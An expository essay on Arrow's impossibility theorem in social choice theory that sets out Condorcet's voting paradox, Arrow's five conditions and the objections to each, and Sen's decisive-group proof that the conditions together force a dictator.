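# Arrow's impossibility theorem and Amartya Sen's critique of preference aggregation

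## The question Arrow asked

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into a common ranking or decision. The American economist Kenneth Arrow published it in 1950 and developed it the next year in a monograph, *Social Choice and Individual Values*. He proved that, with three or more options, any rule that turns every possible combination of individual rankings into a consistent social ranking and meets a few mild conditions must let one person's preferences always prevail. The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen later attributed the result to how little information about people such rules may use. He also argued that individual welfare, however well measured, is too narrow a basis for judging a society, because it leaves out rights and freedom.

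The options can be candidates, policies, public projects or distributions of income. Arrow wrote for welfare economics, the branch of economics that asks which arrangements are better for a society, and he treated voting and the market as two ways of combining many people's tastes into a social choice. He asked whether a group can choose consistently, as economists expect a single rational person to do.

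### Three voters and no ranking

Arrow began with an old puzzle, which he illustrated in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) with a community of three people choosing among disarmament (A), cold war (B) and hot war (C). From best to worst, person 1 ranks them ABC, person 2 BCA and person 3 CAB. A natural way to find the community's ranking is to compare the options two at a time and put the one that more people prefer above the other.

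| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Majority choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | 1 and 3 | 2 | A |
| B against C | 1 and 2 | 3 | B |
| C against A | 2 and 3 | 1 | C |

Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C. The third vote puts C above A, so no ranking agrees with all three votes. There isn't even a best option, because whichever one the community picks, two of its three members prefer the same alternative. Each person's own ranking is consistent, and the inconsistency arises only when the rankings are combined. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this "paradox of voting" in 1785.

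A committee in this position will still reach a decision, but the result depends on the order of the votes. If it first votes on A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with C against A, C wins and then loses to B. Arrow remarked that deliberative bodies mostly use successive pairwise votes, and he thought that recent Congresses had shown the same pattern over federal aid to schools, where the options were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

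Three people can strictly rank three options in 216 combinations (6 × 6 × 6), and only 12 of these produce a cycle. Arrow granted that the paradox need not occur, but he objected that a method which breaks down on some combinations is an unsatisfactory way of determining what society prefers unless we can rule out those combinations in advance.

Condorcet, his contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) and Duncan Black had all approached the question of whether a better method exists by studying how particular procedures behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that Arrow instead began by listing properties that a procedure ought to have, and then asked which procedures have them. A result of that kind covers every procedure, including those that nobody has invented yet.

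### The terms of the question

To ask about all procedures, Arrow needed exact definitions. Five of them carry the whole theorem.

- An alternative, or social state, is one of the options that the group is ranking. Notation: x, y and z are alternatives, and X is the set of all of them.
- An ordering is a ranking that compares every pair of alternatives and is transitive, with ties allowed. Notation: x Rᵢ y means that person i finds x at least as good as y; for all x, y and z, either x Rᵢ y or y Rᵢ x (or both), and if x Rᵢ y and y Rᵢ z, then x Rᵢ z.
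- A profile is a list with one ordering for each person. Notation: ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ for n people.
- A social welfare function is a rule that assigns a social ordering to each profile. Notation: f⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ = R.
- A dictator is a person whose every strict preference becomes the social preference, whatever the others prefer. Notation: person d is a dictator if, for every profile and all x and y, x P_d y implies x P y, where P stands for strict preference ("x R y but not y R x").

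The output R must be an ordering in the same sense as the inputs. Pairwise majority voting fails this requirement for the profile ABC, BCA, CAB because it returns a cycle, so it is not a social welfare function on any set of profiles that includes this one.

Arrow uses "dictator" more narrowly than people do in politics. The term describes the rule and doesn't imply force or bad intentions. Agreeing with the social ranking on one occasion doesn't make someone a dictator, because the definition requires agreement at every profile. If the dictator is indifferent between two alternatives, other people's preferences may decide how society ranks them.

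In Arrow's strictest definition, a "social state" is a complete description of who has which goods, who does what work, and what the community undertakes together, including putting up statues to famous men. People may rank these states by any standard they like, such as their own relative income or how equal incomes are. Arrow called such a ranking a person's values, as opposed to tastes, which concern only one's own consumption. He conceded that we feel some preferences concern matters that are none of a person's business, but said that these cannot be identified by formal analysis, because a man's dislike of factory smoke on his grounds has the same form as his distaste for "heathenism" in a distant country, and deciding which of the two should count is itself a value judgment.

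A social welfare function also has to be in place, like a constitution, before anyone knows what the preferences are.

### Why only rankings

A profile does not include how strongly each person prefers one option to another. In the three-person cycle, person 1 might dread hot war while the other two are nearly indifferent among the options, and many people would find the choice easy if they knew this. Arrow deliberately excluded such information, for reasons that go back to a dispute among economists in the 1930s.

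Welfare economics had grown out of utilitarianism. In his 1998 Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen traces it to Jeremy Bentham, who in the late eighteenth century proposed to judge the social interest by adding up people's utilities. Francis Edgeworth, Alfred Marshall and A. C. Pigou built an economics on that basis. It held that the more income a person has, the less an extra pound is worth to him, so an extra pound is worth less to a rich man than to a poor man. Moving a pound from the rich man to the poor man would therefore raise total utility, provided that production did not suffer.

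The British economist Lionel Robbins (1932) attacked the middle step. He pointed out that diminishing marginal utility is a claim about the satisfaction one person gets from each additional pound, and implies nothing about how that person's satisfaction compares with someone else's. If you and I disagree about whether A prefers one good to another, we can ask A or watch what A does. But if we disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking them doesn't help, since each may claim to get more. A blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction, and neither A nor B can observe the other's mind by introspection. If a member of some caste insisted that his people get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as people of lower castes, we could be indignant but could not prove him wrong.

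This argument is good, but it supports only a limited conclusion. Robbins held that comparing people's satisfactions "involves an element of conventional valuation" and so has no place in pure science, not that nobody should make such comparisons. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, his 1938 reply to the economist Roy Harrod, he described the practical implications of their differences as very slender. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes the reply at length, though it is a commentary from an institute devoted to the Austrian School, whose leading figures did want to ban the comparisons. In the reply, Robbins describes his own politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and asks only that economists openly state that the assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction is an ethical one. Sen's lecture credits Robbins with the line most often quoted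 against comparisons, "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind", but Robbins was quoting the Victorian economist W. S. Jevons.

From the 1940s, a "new welfare economics" tried to avoid comparing one person's welfare with another's by relying on a single criterion, the Pareto comparison. It counts a change as an improvement if it makes everyone better off (or, in a common variant, at least one person better off and nobody worse off). This criterion leaves most questions open. In Arrow's example, abolishing an excise tax, with suitable adjustments to incomes and other taxes, can benefit everybody, but many different adjustments would do so, and they favour different people. The Pareto comparison gives no way to choose among them. Nicholas Kaldor proposed ranking one state above another if its gainers could compensate its losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay.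 Tibor Scitovsky then found cases where this test ranks x above y and also y above x.

Abram Bergson in 1938 and Paul Samuelson in 1947 sought a function that would rank all social states, using explicit ethical judgments about distribution but taking from individuals only their orderings. They called it a social welfare function, a name Arrow borrowed for something more demanding. Bergson's function could be tailored to people's actual tastes, whereas Arrow wanted one rule fixed in advance for all the profiles of individual orderings that might arise. His conditions also link what the rule does at one profile with what it does at another. Ian Little objected in 1952 that if tastes change, we have a new world and a new social ordering, and there is no reason why the new ordering should bear any particular relation to the old. That objection has some force against the conditions that link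 profiles, but much less against asking for a rule that works on more than one profile, since anyone designing a procedure before the votes are in needs such a rule.

Arrow kept the ban on comparing utility between people. In his 1950 article he assumed that utility "is not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare economics", and in the monograph he added that it seems senseless to add one person's utility to another's. Even if we could measure how strongly each person feels, on a separate scale for each, we would have no way of saying how much stronger one person's preference must be to outweigh someone else's opposite preference, so we could not use the measurements. That leaves only a ranking from each person. Formally, these rankings are equivalent to a pile of ranked ballots, so a theorem meant for welfare economics also applies to elections.

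Arrow acknowledged that his result depends heavily on the ban. He restated his theorem as a conditional: if we exclude comparisons of utility between persons, the only satisfactory methods that work over a wide range of preferences are either dictatorial or "imposed", meaning that they fix the ranking of some pair of alternatives regardless of what anyone wants. Sen's later work starts by allowing these comparisons.

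### Two meanings of "individualistic"

A rule that builds the social ordering from individual orderings is individualistic in the sense that the social ordering depends only on the preferences or welfare of individuals. This differs from what Arrow called the Platonic case, where one social good holds regardless of what people want, and from a society that follows a sacred code. Bentham's sum of utilities is also individualistic in this sense, although it uses information that Arrow excluded.

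In his article, Arrow used "individualistic" in a different sense, for the assumptions that each person compares social states only by what he consumes and how much he works, and that he prefers more of each good to less. His monograph has a chapter called "The Individualistic Assumptions". Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, count that chapter among the first contributions to the study of Arrow's conditions where people have selfish preferences over several private goods.

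The two meanings of "individualistic" are independent. Altruists who settle everything by vote are individualistic only in the first sense, and egoists governed by a religious code only in the second. Confusing the two can lead readers to conclude, wrongly, that the impossibility arises because Arrow let people have opinions about each other's lives, and that it would disappear if they had opinions only about their own.

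Arrow tested this. Suppose that two people share ten units each of two goods, and consider three ways of dividing them:

| Division | Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x | 5 and 1 | 5 and 9 |
| y | 4 and 2 | 6 and 8 |
| z | 3 and 3 | 7 and 7 |

From each row of the table to the next, each person gains some of one good and loses some of the other. Even if both are selfish and prefer more to less, they can therefore rank x, y and z in any order, which is all the proof of the theorem requires. With a single good, everybody has only one possible ranking, by the size of his own share, and Arrow could write down a rule that meets his conditions: put states with more total output higher, and rank states with equal output by any fixed list of distributions. But preferences then never vary, so the rule hardly has to respond to them. Le Breton and Weymark, surveying five decades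 of work on social welfare functions, report that some version of the impossibility typically holds on economically realistic domains, with one notable exception where the alternatives lie along a single line.

From here on, "individualistic" has only the first meaning. It describes how the social ordering depends on people and leaves open what they care about.

In that sense, individualistic rules without a dictator exist. One such rule gives each alternative two points for every first place, one for every second and none for a third, then ranks the alternatives by total. Totals can always be ranked, so the rule produces an ordering for every profile. In the three-person cycle, A, B and C get three points each, and a three-way tie is an ordering. Nobody is a dictator. Person 1, for example, strictly prefers A to B, but society ranks them equally. Arrow reached his impossibility by requiring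 more, above all that the social ranking of two alternatives should not depend on what people think of any third, which points voting violates. Whether to require that is open to argument, as is the ban on comparing utilities, so the question has to be stated without either. Given a finite group of two or more people and three or more alternatives, which rules make the social ordering depend only on the individuals' preferences or welfare, produce an ordering whatever those are, and make nobody a dictator?

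## What each of Arrow's conditions requires

Points voting is one way to combine individual rankings into a social ranking, but it violates Arrow's independence condition, which requires society's ranking of any two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two. It does satisfy his Pareto condition, which requires society to prefer one option to another whenever every member does.

Modern statements of the theorem use five conditions.

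- Unrestricted domain: the rule must return a result for every possible combination of individual orderings. Notation: the domain of f contains every profile ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ of orderings of X.
- Social ordering: the result must be complete and transitive, and so never a cycle. Notation: for every profile in the domain, f⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ is an ordering of X.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, society ranks x above y. Notation: for every profile and all x and y, if x Pᵢ y for every person i, then x P y.
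- Independence (in full, "independence of irrelevant alternatives"): the social ranking of x and y depends on individual preferences only through those between x and y. Notation: if each person ranks x and y the same way in ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ as in ⟨R*₁, …, R*ₙ⟩, then f ranks x and y the same way at both profiles.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no dictator, in the sense already defined.

With three or more alternatives and a finite group of two or more people, no social welfare function satisfies all five conditions. Arrow did not list social ordering as a condition because he built it into the definition of a social welfare function. Listing it separately makes it easier to ask what would follow from dropping it.

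Arrow called these conditions value judgments that "could be called into question", and he took them to stand for two ideals, the sovereignty of citizens and rational choice. Many writers call them axioms, which can mislead. Someone can reject a condition and still accept the proof, so each condition needs its own defence.

### From the 1951 list to the 1963 list

Arrow's original list had two conditions in place of weak Pareto: positive association and non-imposition. Positive association requires that if society prefers x to y, it still does after x rises or keeps its place in everyone's ranking and nothing else changes. Non-imposition requires that, for any pair of alternatives, society could rank either one above the other if individuals had the right preferences. Arrow wrote that under a rule that breaks this condition, "some preferences are taboo".

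Together with independence, these two conditions imply weak Pareto. For any x and y, non-imposition means that society prefers x to y at some profile. If x then moves to the top of everyone's ranking, society still prefers x to y by positive association, and now every person does too. By independence, the social ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two, so society must prefer x to y at every profile where everyone does.

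In the 1963 second edition of his monograph, Arrow assumed weak Pareto directly and dropped both older conditions. The newer theorem is stronger because it assumes less, so it also covers rules under which an alternative can fall in the social ranking because somebody has come to like it better. The revision also dealt with a minor error that Blau had found in 1957 in the original 1951 statement. Blau published a correct version, and Arrow then noticed a redundant condition in it, as Le Breton and Weymark report.

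### Unrestricted domain

Three alternatives can be ordered in 13 ways: six without ties, three with a tie for first place, three with a tie for last, and one with all three tied. Three people can therefore produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles, and the rule must return a result for each. The philosopher Christian List, in *Social Choice Theory*, treats a rule as a table with one row for each profile, so the number of possible rules is the number of possible results raised to the power of the number of profiles. Here that is 13 to the power of 2,197, a number with 2,448 digits.

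Arrow's condition of unrestricted domain requires the rule to produce a ranking for every logically possible combination of individual preferences, because the rule is chosen before those preferences are known. The condition excludes, for example, a committee's rule that follows the majority ranking when there is one and returns nothing when majority preferences form a cycle. When this rule gives a ranking, it meets the other four conditions.

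Arrow accepted that a rule need not handle preferences that cannot occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his concession that if people value social states solely by their own consumption, the rule need only cover orderings of that kind. When selfish people divide a pie, for example, the rule need not cover somebody who wants a smaller slice. But the impossibility doesn't depend on very unusual combinations of preferences. Le Breton and Weymark note that it still holds if nobody is ever indifferent. Even with many alternatives, a typical proof requires only that people can rank some three of them in any way, however predictable their opinions about the rest.

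When there is more than one good, self-interested people still have that freedom, as the three ways of dividing two goods showed. Arrow concluded in 1950 that in this case no satisfactory rule exists for people who care only about their own consumption. His published proof considers two people and three divisions, so it establishes a dictator only over those three divisions. Le Breton and Weymark survey later proofs of this kind, which extend the result to more alternatives by linking overlapping triples. Whoever dictates over one triple must also dictate over the next, because the two triples share a pair of alternatives.

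Arrow thought this result undermined much of the welfare economics of his day. Economists were looking for states in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing, as a first step toward ranking them. If people are merely selfish, no satisfactory ranking can follow. Arrow called the usual study of such states under those assumptions pointless, though he allowed that it might be of some use if we knew more about people's preferences.

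Arrow also thought that a shared ethic would not help if it concerned only how well everyone's selfish tastes are satisfied. People might agree that a change that benefits everyone is an improvement, and agree on how welfare should be distributed, while their tastes in consumption remain free to vary. Their shared ethic would then be a rule that turns each set of tastes into a social ordering, so the theorem would apply to it. He concluded that a social optimum can exist only if people's values include norms that market behaviour cannot realise, and if those norms are similar enough across people.

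### Social ordering

Arrow first justified this condition by analogy with individuals. A rational person ranks the options consistently, and the social ranking was also supposed to "reflect rational choice-making". The condition excludes pairwise majority voting, which can produce cycles. When Arrow reviewed what makes a method satisfactory in 1950, this condition was the only part he considered "at all in dispute". He kept it because he thought dropping it would have such radical consequences that it was worth first finding out what followed from keeping it.

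In 1954, James Buchanan criticised Arrow for requiring collective choice to be rational. He argued that rationality is a property of individual choice and that a society is not a person. On this view, a majority cycle shows that people disagree, but it does not imply that anyone reasoned badly.

Arrow replied in 1963 with a different reason why transitivity matters. It makes a group's choice independent of the path the group takes to reach it. Charles Plott developed this idea in 1973. Suppose that a committee splits the options into smaller sets, picks the best from each, and then chooses among its picks. Suppose also that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the committee starts with the sets {A, B} and {B, C}, it picks A and B, and then A. If it starts with {A, C} and {B, C}, it picks C and B, and then B, even though its members' preferences are the same.

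This is a good answer to Buchanan, because it doesn't treat society as a person. Any voter has reason to complain if whoever arranges the agenda can determine the result. But the argument supports less than Arrow needed. Plott showed that path independence requires transitivity only of strict social preference. Ties need not be transitive, so society could rank x level with y, and y level with z, and still put x above z. This weaker requirement permits some additional rules, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allan Gibbard proved that they all give a veto to each member of some group.

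### Weak Pareto

Arrow called the principle of following a unanimous preference "not debatable except perhaps on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". It rules out government by a sacred code that ranks x above y even when everyone in the society prefers y.

The theorem fails without the Pareto condition, obvious as the condition may seem. A rule that declares all alternatives equally good at every profile meets the other four conditions, and so does a rule that reverses one person's ranking.

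The main objection comes from Sen, who showed in 1970 that weak Pareto, combined with an unrestricted domain, conflicts with giving each person a private sphere in which their own preferences prevail. He also argued that even unanimous preferences are not always a sufficient moral reason for ranking one state above another. In the condition's defence, it applies only where everyone strictly prefers one state to another, so a single dissenting or indifferent person is enough to make it inapplicable. Overriding it means giving all the members of a society something that each of them considers worse. This defence shows that the condition is undemanding, but it doesn't answer Sen, because everyone does agree in his examples.

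### Non-dictatorship

Arrow was looking for collective methods of choice, so his non-dictatorship condition excludes any rule that always follows one person's strict preferences. It excludes a rule that copies person 1's ranking, and also a rule that copies person 1's ranking but lets person 2 settle any ties.

The non-dictatorship condition excludes very little besides dictatorship. Suppose a committee of three gives two points for a first place and one for a second, but counts person 1's points three times. If person 1 ranks the options ABC and the other two rank them BCA, A gets six points and B gets seven, so person 1 can lose and is not a dictator. Most people would still consider the rule unfair. Anonymity, a stronger condition, would exclude it by requiring the social ranking to stay the same when people swap preferences. Arrow's theorem is more striking because he proved it without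 assuming anonymity.

The non-dictatorship condition may be too strong in one respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man called Zelig, who has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever is closest to him. He sits on a committee of three that decides by pairwise majority vote. Whenever Zelig strictly prefers x to y, so does the member next to him, and their two votes make a majority. The committee therefore always adopts his strict preferences, which makes him a dictator by Arrow's definition, even though he only copies others and the committee's procedure is as democratic as any.

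The definition requires only that society's preferences match one person's, which does not prove that he influences them. But Zelig counts as a dictator only because his habits limit which profiles can arise. With an unrestricted domain, some profiles have Zelig preferring x to y while both of his colleagues prefer y to x. The majority then overrules him, so he is no longer a dictator. Someone who gets his way in every such profile, even when everyone else disagrees, is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by a dictator. Non-dictatorship is therefore a reasonable part of Arrow's list, although it can mislead when applied to a group whose members' preferences depend on one another.

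### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Independence requires society's ranking of x and y to depend only on who prefers x, who prefers y and who is indifferent. Arrow remarked that, in a generalised sense, this makes every method of social choice a kind of voting. Each of three people can prefer x, prefer y or be indifferent, so there are only 27 patterns of preference over the pair. Three alternatives make three pairs, so 81 entries describe the whole rule, compared with 2,197 rows in the table without independence. Independence is the hardest of the five conditions to justify, and writers on the theorem have offered surprisingly few arguments for it.

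The condition restricts only how a rule uses preferences, so the rule may still consider other facts about x and y, such as how equally each distributes income. Some writers give the same name to a stricter condition, under which the rule may use only whether each person finds x at least as good as y, and so can't distinguish strict preference for x from indifference. Suppose a society wants to adopt a reform if everyone thinks it an improvement, but to keep the status quo if everyone is indifferent. Arrow's condition allows this sensible policy, but the stricter one forbids it, because in both cases everyone finds the reform at least as good as the status quo.

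The standard example of a rule that violates independence is the Borda count, a points method that Nicholas of Cusa recommended in the fifteenth century for electing Holy Roman Emperors. With four candidates, each voter gives four points to his first choice, three to his second, two to his third and one to his last. Suppose voter 1 ranks the candidates ABCD and voters 2 and 3 rank them BACD. Voter 1 then moves B from second place to last.

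| Voter 1's ranking | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABCD | 10 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| ACDB | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 |

B led A by 11 points to 10, and now A leads B by 10 to 9. Voter 1 still prefers A to B, and the other two still prefer B to A. The social ranking of the pair reversed because voter 1 now ranks B below C and D.

A supporter of the Borda count can reply that Voter 1 used to place nobody between A and B and now places two candidates there, which suggests that he now prefers A to B more strongly. In effect, the method uses the number of candidates between two options to estimate how strongly a voter prefers one to the other. The estimate is poor because it depends on who else is standing, but it carries some information.

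Arrow wanted to exclude information about strength of preference. He pointed out that independence and the domain condition together rule out comparisons of utility between people, whether by direct measurement or "by comparison with other alternative social states". Limiting the rule to rankings would not have excluded this information, because a rule such as Borda's can roughly infer strength from the rankings themselves. Anyone who thinks that strength of preference should count therefore has a reason to reject independence as well as the limit to rankings.

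Arrow's best-known argument for the condition concerns a candidate who dies after the ballots are in. Surely, he wrote, we should strike the dead candidate's name from every ballot and work out the winner from the names that remain. Otherwise the result would depend on the accident of whether the death came before or after polling day. He gave an example with three voters and the same points as above. Two voters rank the candidates x, y, z, w, and the third ranks them z, w, x, y. x wins with ten points, and z comes second with eight. If we remove y, whom every voter ranked below x, and recount with three points for first place, two for second and one for third, x and z tie with seven points each.

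But the death in this story removes an alternative without changing anyone's preferences. Independence, as Arrow stated it, compares two profiles over the same alternatives. Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused his condition with another one. A society that has already counted the points could strike y from the final ranking, and x would still beat z by ten to eight.

Bordes and Tideman took the opposite view in 1991, and the example can be connected with the condition. Suppose we require that striking names from the ballots and recounting must always rank the remaining names in the same order as striking those names from the original result does. If we strike every name except x and y, the ballots contain only people's preferences between those two, so the social ranking of x and y can depend on nothing else in their preferences, which is what independence requires. The requirement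 about recounting is open to dispute, though, and a supporter of the Borda count has no reason to accept it.

Arrow applied the same idea to the distribution of goods. In his example, wine-lovers and abstainers divide bread and wine in a way everyone considers fair, with the wine-lovers taking more wine and less bread. Then all the wine is destroyed. Arrow thought the wine-lovers should not now get more than an equal share of the bread, because "desires in conflict with reality are not entitled to consideration". He presented this as his own value judgment, and someone who thinks the wine-lovers lost more could reasonably disagree.

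In 1963 Arrow added the argument that welfare judgments should rest on observable behaviour. Ideally, he argued, we could observe people's preferences among the options open to them, but not among options that society cannot choose. Gerry Mackie objected in 2003 that this argument confuses two meanings of "irrelevant". His example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, is the American presidential election of 2000. Whether society preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush should not depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, who was not running. But independence also forbids using their views of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot, even though preferences about him were as easy to observe as any others in that election.

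Arrow can partly answer this objection, because he assumed that a society uses one ranking for repeated choices, sometimes from a shorter list. The ranking of Gore and Bush would then also have to apply to a contest between just the two of them, in which no ballot would record opinions of Nader. But Mackie is right about a single election with three names on the ballot, where the argument from observation gives no reason to ignore part of what the voters wrote down.

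Iain McLean argued in 2003 that voting methods ought to satisfy independence because without it there is "gross manipulability". Arrow did not use this argument, but it is a better one for elections. Under Borda's method, for example, if voter 1's true ranking is ABCD, he can make A win by reporting ACDB, as long as the other two voters don't retaliate by putting A last. Borda reportedly replied to this complaint that he had designed his method for honest people, and Nicholas of Cusa wanted voters to swear oaths and strip themselves of all sins before they voted.

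That argument applies only where people cast ballots and can gain by misreporting their preferences. List observes that a restriction to rankings may be easier to defend for a voting method than for a method of evaluating welfare, and the same goes for independence. A planner who already knows how a policy affects people, and wants to judge whether it makes their society better off, does not have to guard against tactical votes, so independence would only make her discard some of what she knows.

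## Why the conditions together produce a dictator

Four of Arrow's conditions (unrestricted domain, social ordering, weak Pareto and independence) have nothing to do with dictators, yet any rule that satisfies all four has one. The proof concerns groups whose shared preference always becomes society's preference. Under a rule that satisfies the four conditions, a group with this power over one pair of alternatives has it over every pair, and any such group of two or more people contains a smaller one with the same power. In a finite society, moving to smaller and smaller groups therefore ends with one person, who is the dictator.

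The version given here is essentially Sen's. It requires no mathematics beyond keeping track of who ranks what above what.

### Decisive groups

The proof uses a strong and a weak notion of getting one's way.

- A group G is decisive for x over y if society strictly prefers x to y whenever every member of G does, whatever everyone else prefers. Notation: for every profile, if x Pᵢ y for every i in G, then x P y.
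- A group G is almost decisive for x over y if society strictly prefers x to y whenever every member of G does and everyone else strictly prefers y to x. Notation: for every profile, if x Pᵢ y for every i in G and y Pⱼ x for every j outside G, then x P y.

A decisive group is always almost decisive, because a group that wins whatever the others think also wins when they all oppose it. But an almost decisive group may not be decisive. Suppose that three people use a rule under which the smaller side wins unless everyone agrees. Person 1 then gets x over y when the other two prefer y, but loses if one of them also prefers x.

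A group can be decisive for one option over another without being decisive for the reverse. If a committee needs a two-thirds majority to change its rules, a minority of more than a third can keep an old rule but cannot bring in a new one. A dictator is a single person who is decisive for every pair in both directions.

### Step 1: power over one pair spreads to all pairs

Suppose that G is almost decisive for x over y, and take two other alternatives, a and b. Let people have these rankings, from best to worst:

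| Who | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone in G | a, x, y, b |
| Others who prefer a to b | a, y, b, x |
| Others who prefer b to a | y, b, a, x |
| Others who are indifferent between a and b | y, then a and b level, then x |

Unrestricted domain requires the rule to rank the alternatives at this profile, and the other conditions determine part of the result.

1. Everyone puts a above x, so society does too, by weak Pareto.
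2. Everyone in G puts x above y, and everyone else puts y above x. Society therefore puts x above y, because G is almost decisive for that pair.
3. Everyone puts y above b, so society does too, again by weak Pareto.
4. Society now has a above x, x above y and y above b. By transitivity, it puts a above b.

The argument holds whatever the people outside G think about a and b. In any other profile where every member of G prefers a to b, we can move x and y in each person's ranking until it matches the table, without changing anyone's preference between a and b. Society prefers a to b in the rearranged profile, so by independence it also does in the original one. G is therefore decisive for a over b in the strong sense.

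When the new pair shares an alternative with the old one, a shorter chain is enough. Let z be any third alternative.

- To get from x over y to x over z, let G rank xyz and let everyone else put y above both x and z. Society puts x above y because G is almost decisive, and y above z by weak Pareto, so it puts x above z.
- To get from x over y to z over y, let G rank zxy and let everyone else put both z and y above x. Society puts z above x by weak Pareto and x above y because G is almost decisive, so it puts z above y.

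In both cases we leave open how the outsiders rank the new pair, and independence again makes G decisive for it. By alternating the two moves, we can extend G's decisiveness from x over y to x over z, y over z, y over x, z over x, z over y and finally back to x over y. G was at first only almost decisive for x over y, and it is now decisive for all six ordered pairs of these three alternatives. The same moves extend the result to every pair in a longer list. The textbook chapter *Arrow's impossibility result* describes this as contagion.

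### What the spread implies

Independence alone allows a rule to treat different pairs differently. Suppose a hospital is ranking four uses for an empty building. It might want its paediatricians to decide whether a children's ward is better than an adult ward, and its teaching staff to decide whether a lecture hall is better than a laboratory. Step 1 rules this out, because if the paediatricians prevail over everyone else on the wards, they also prevail on the lecture hall and the laboratory, which they may know nothing about.

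Together, the conditions force the rule to ignore what the alternatives are and consider only who prefers which. A group that can decide one subject must therefore have the same power over every other. This requirement is usually called neutrality. Whether a society should accept it is a moral question, but Arrow did not list it among his conditions, even though it follows from them.

This holds only where the people with power have a strict preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when a dictator is indifferent, features of the alternatives such as equality or respect for rights can still affect the social ranking.

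The appeal to independence is the most questionable part of step 1. Let x be the children's ward, y the adult ward, a the lecture hall and b the laboratory. At the profile in the table, there is a decent argument for putting the lecture hall above the laboratory even if most of the staff disagree. Everyone ranks the lecture hall above the children's ward and the adult ward above the laboratory, and the paediatricians have authority over the wards. At another profile, everyone may rank the lecture hall and the laboratory as before but put both wards at the bottom. The argument then no longer applies, but independence still requires the same verdict, because the rule may not use anyone's ranking of the wards to compare the lecture hall with the laboratory.

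### Step 2: a decisive group contains a smaller one

Because of step 1, we can call a group decisive without naming a pair. Suppose that G is decisive and has at least two members. Split it into two smaller groups, G1 and G2, with at least one person in each, and consider this profile:

| Who | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone in G1 | x, y, z |
| Everyone in G2 | z, x, y |
| Everyone else, if there is anyone else | y, z, x |

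Everyone in G puts x above y, so society does too. The social ordering must also rank y against z, which leaves two possibilities.

- Society puts z above y. Only G2 wants this, and everybody else prefers y to z. By independence, society must do the same whenever opinion on y and z divides in this way, so G2 is almost decisive for z over y. By step 1, it is decisive for every pair.
- Society puts y above z or level with it. Since society puts x above y, transitivity requires it to put x above z. Only G1 wants this, and everybody else prefers z to x. By independence, G1 is almost decisive for x over z, and by step 1 it is decisive for every pair.

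Either way, part of G has all the power that G had.

This profile is the voting cycle, with A, B and C for x, y and z. Let G1 be person 1, with ranking ABC, G2 be person 3, with ranking CAB, and everyone else be person 2, with ranking BCA. Majority voting puts A above B because persons 1 and 3 both do. A consistent rule must then either put A above C, where person 1 wins alone, or put C above B, where person 3 wins alone. Majority voting instead puts B above C and C above A, which creates a cycle.

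Piggins (2017), in *Sen's proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems*, points out that the spread of power in step 1 requires only strict social preference to be transitive, whereas the contraction to smaller groups in step 2 requires full transitivity. This is because every link in the chains of step 1 is a strict preference, but in step 2 y may be level with z. For example, a rule could put one alternative above another if everyone prefers it, and otherwise declare the two level. If G is the whole society, this rule puts x above y at the profile in step 2 but puts z level with both, so neither G1 nor G2 wins alone. The rule's strict preferences are transitive but its ties are not, so it does not produce an ordering. It also lets any one person block a strict social preference, and Piggins uses step 1 to prove Gibbard's theorem about such vetoes.

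The proof fails at a different step for points voting. Suppose that G is a society of three, with person 1 as G1 and persons 2 and 3 as G2, and that a first place earns two points and a second place one. If person 1 ranks xyz and the other two rank zxy, z beats y by four points to one, as persons 2 and 3 prefer. Now let person 1 rank yxz and the other two rank zyx. Nobody's preference between y and z has changed, but y and z now tie with four points each. Without independence, a win at one profile does not make a group almost decisive, so the proof cannot continue.

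### Step 3: one person remains

Weak Pareto implies that the whole society is decisive for every pair. By step 2, any decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group. Each time we apply this step, we leave out at least one person and keep at least one, so repeating it must end with a decisive group of one person. That person is a dictator, which contradicts non-dictatorship and completes the proof.

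If we divide the group as evenly as possible each time, a society of a million people needs at most 20 splits to reach a single person.

The splits identify a dictator the rule already has. Which part of the group is kept at each split depends on how the rule ranks y and z at the profile in step 2, so different rules can have different dictators. No rule can have two, because if they had opposite preferences over x and y, society would have to rank x above y and also y above x.

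*Arrow's impossibility result* presents Arrow's own argument with these steps in a slightly different order. The argument starts with the smallest group that is almost decisive for some pair, and shows that this group cannot have two or more members. Gammie's *Arrow's General Possibility Theorem* translates Sen's 1970 version into a form that a computer can check.

### Why three alternatives and a finite society

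With only two alternatives, majority voting meets all five conditions, provided that it declares a tie when the votes are equal. Transitivity then excludes almost nothing, since a cycle of strict preferences needs at least three alternatives. Both steps of the proof also depend on a third alternative. Step 1 has to go through z even to get from power for x over y to power for y over x, which is why the committee with a two-thirds rule can favour the old rule over the new one without giving anybody power over everything.

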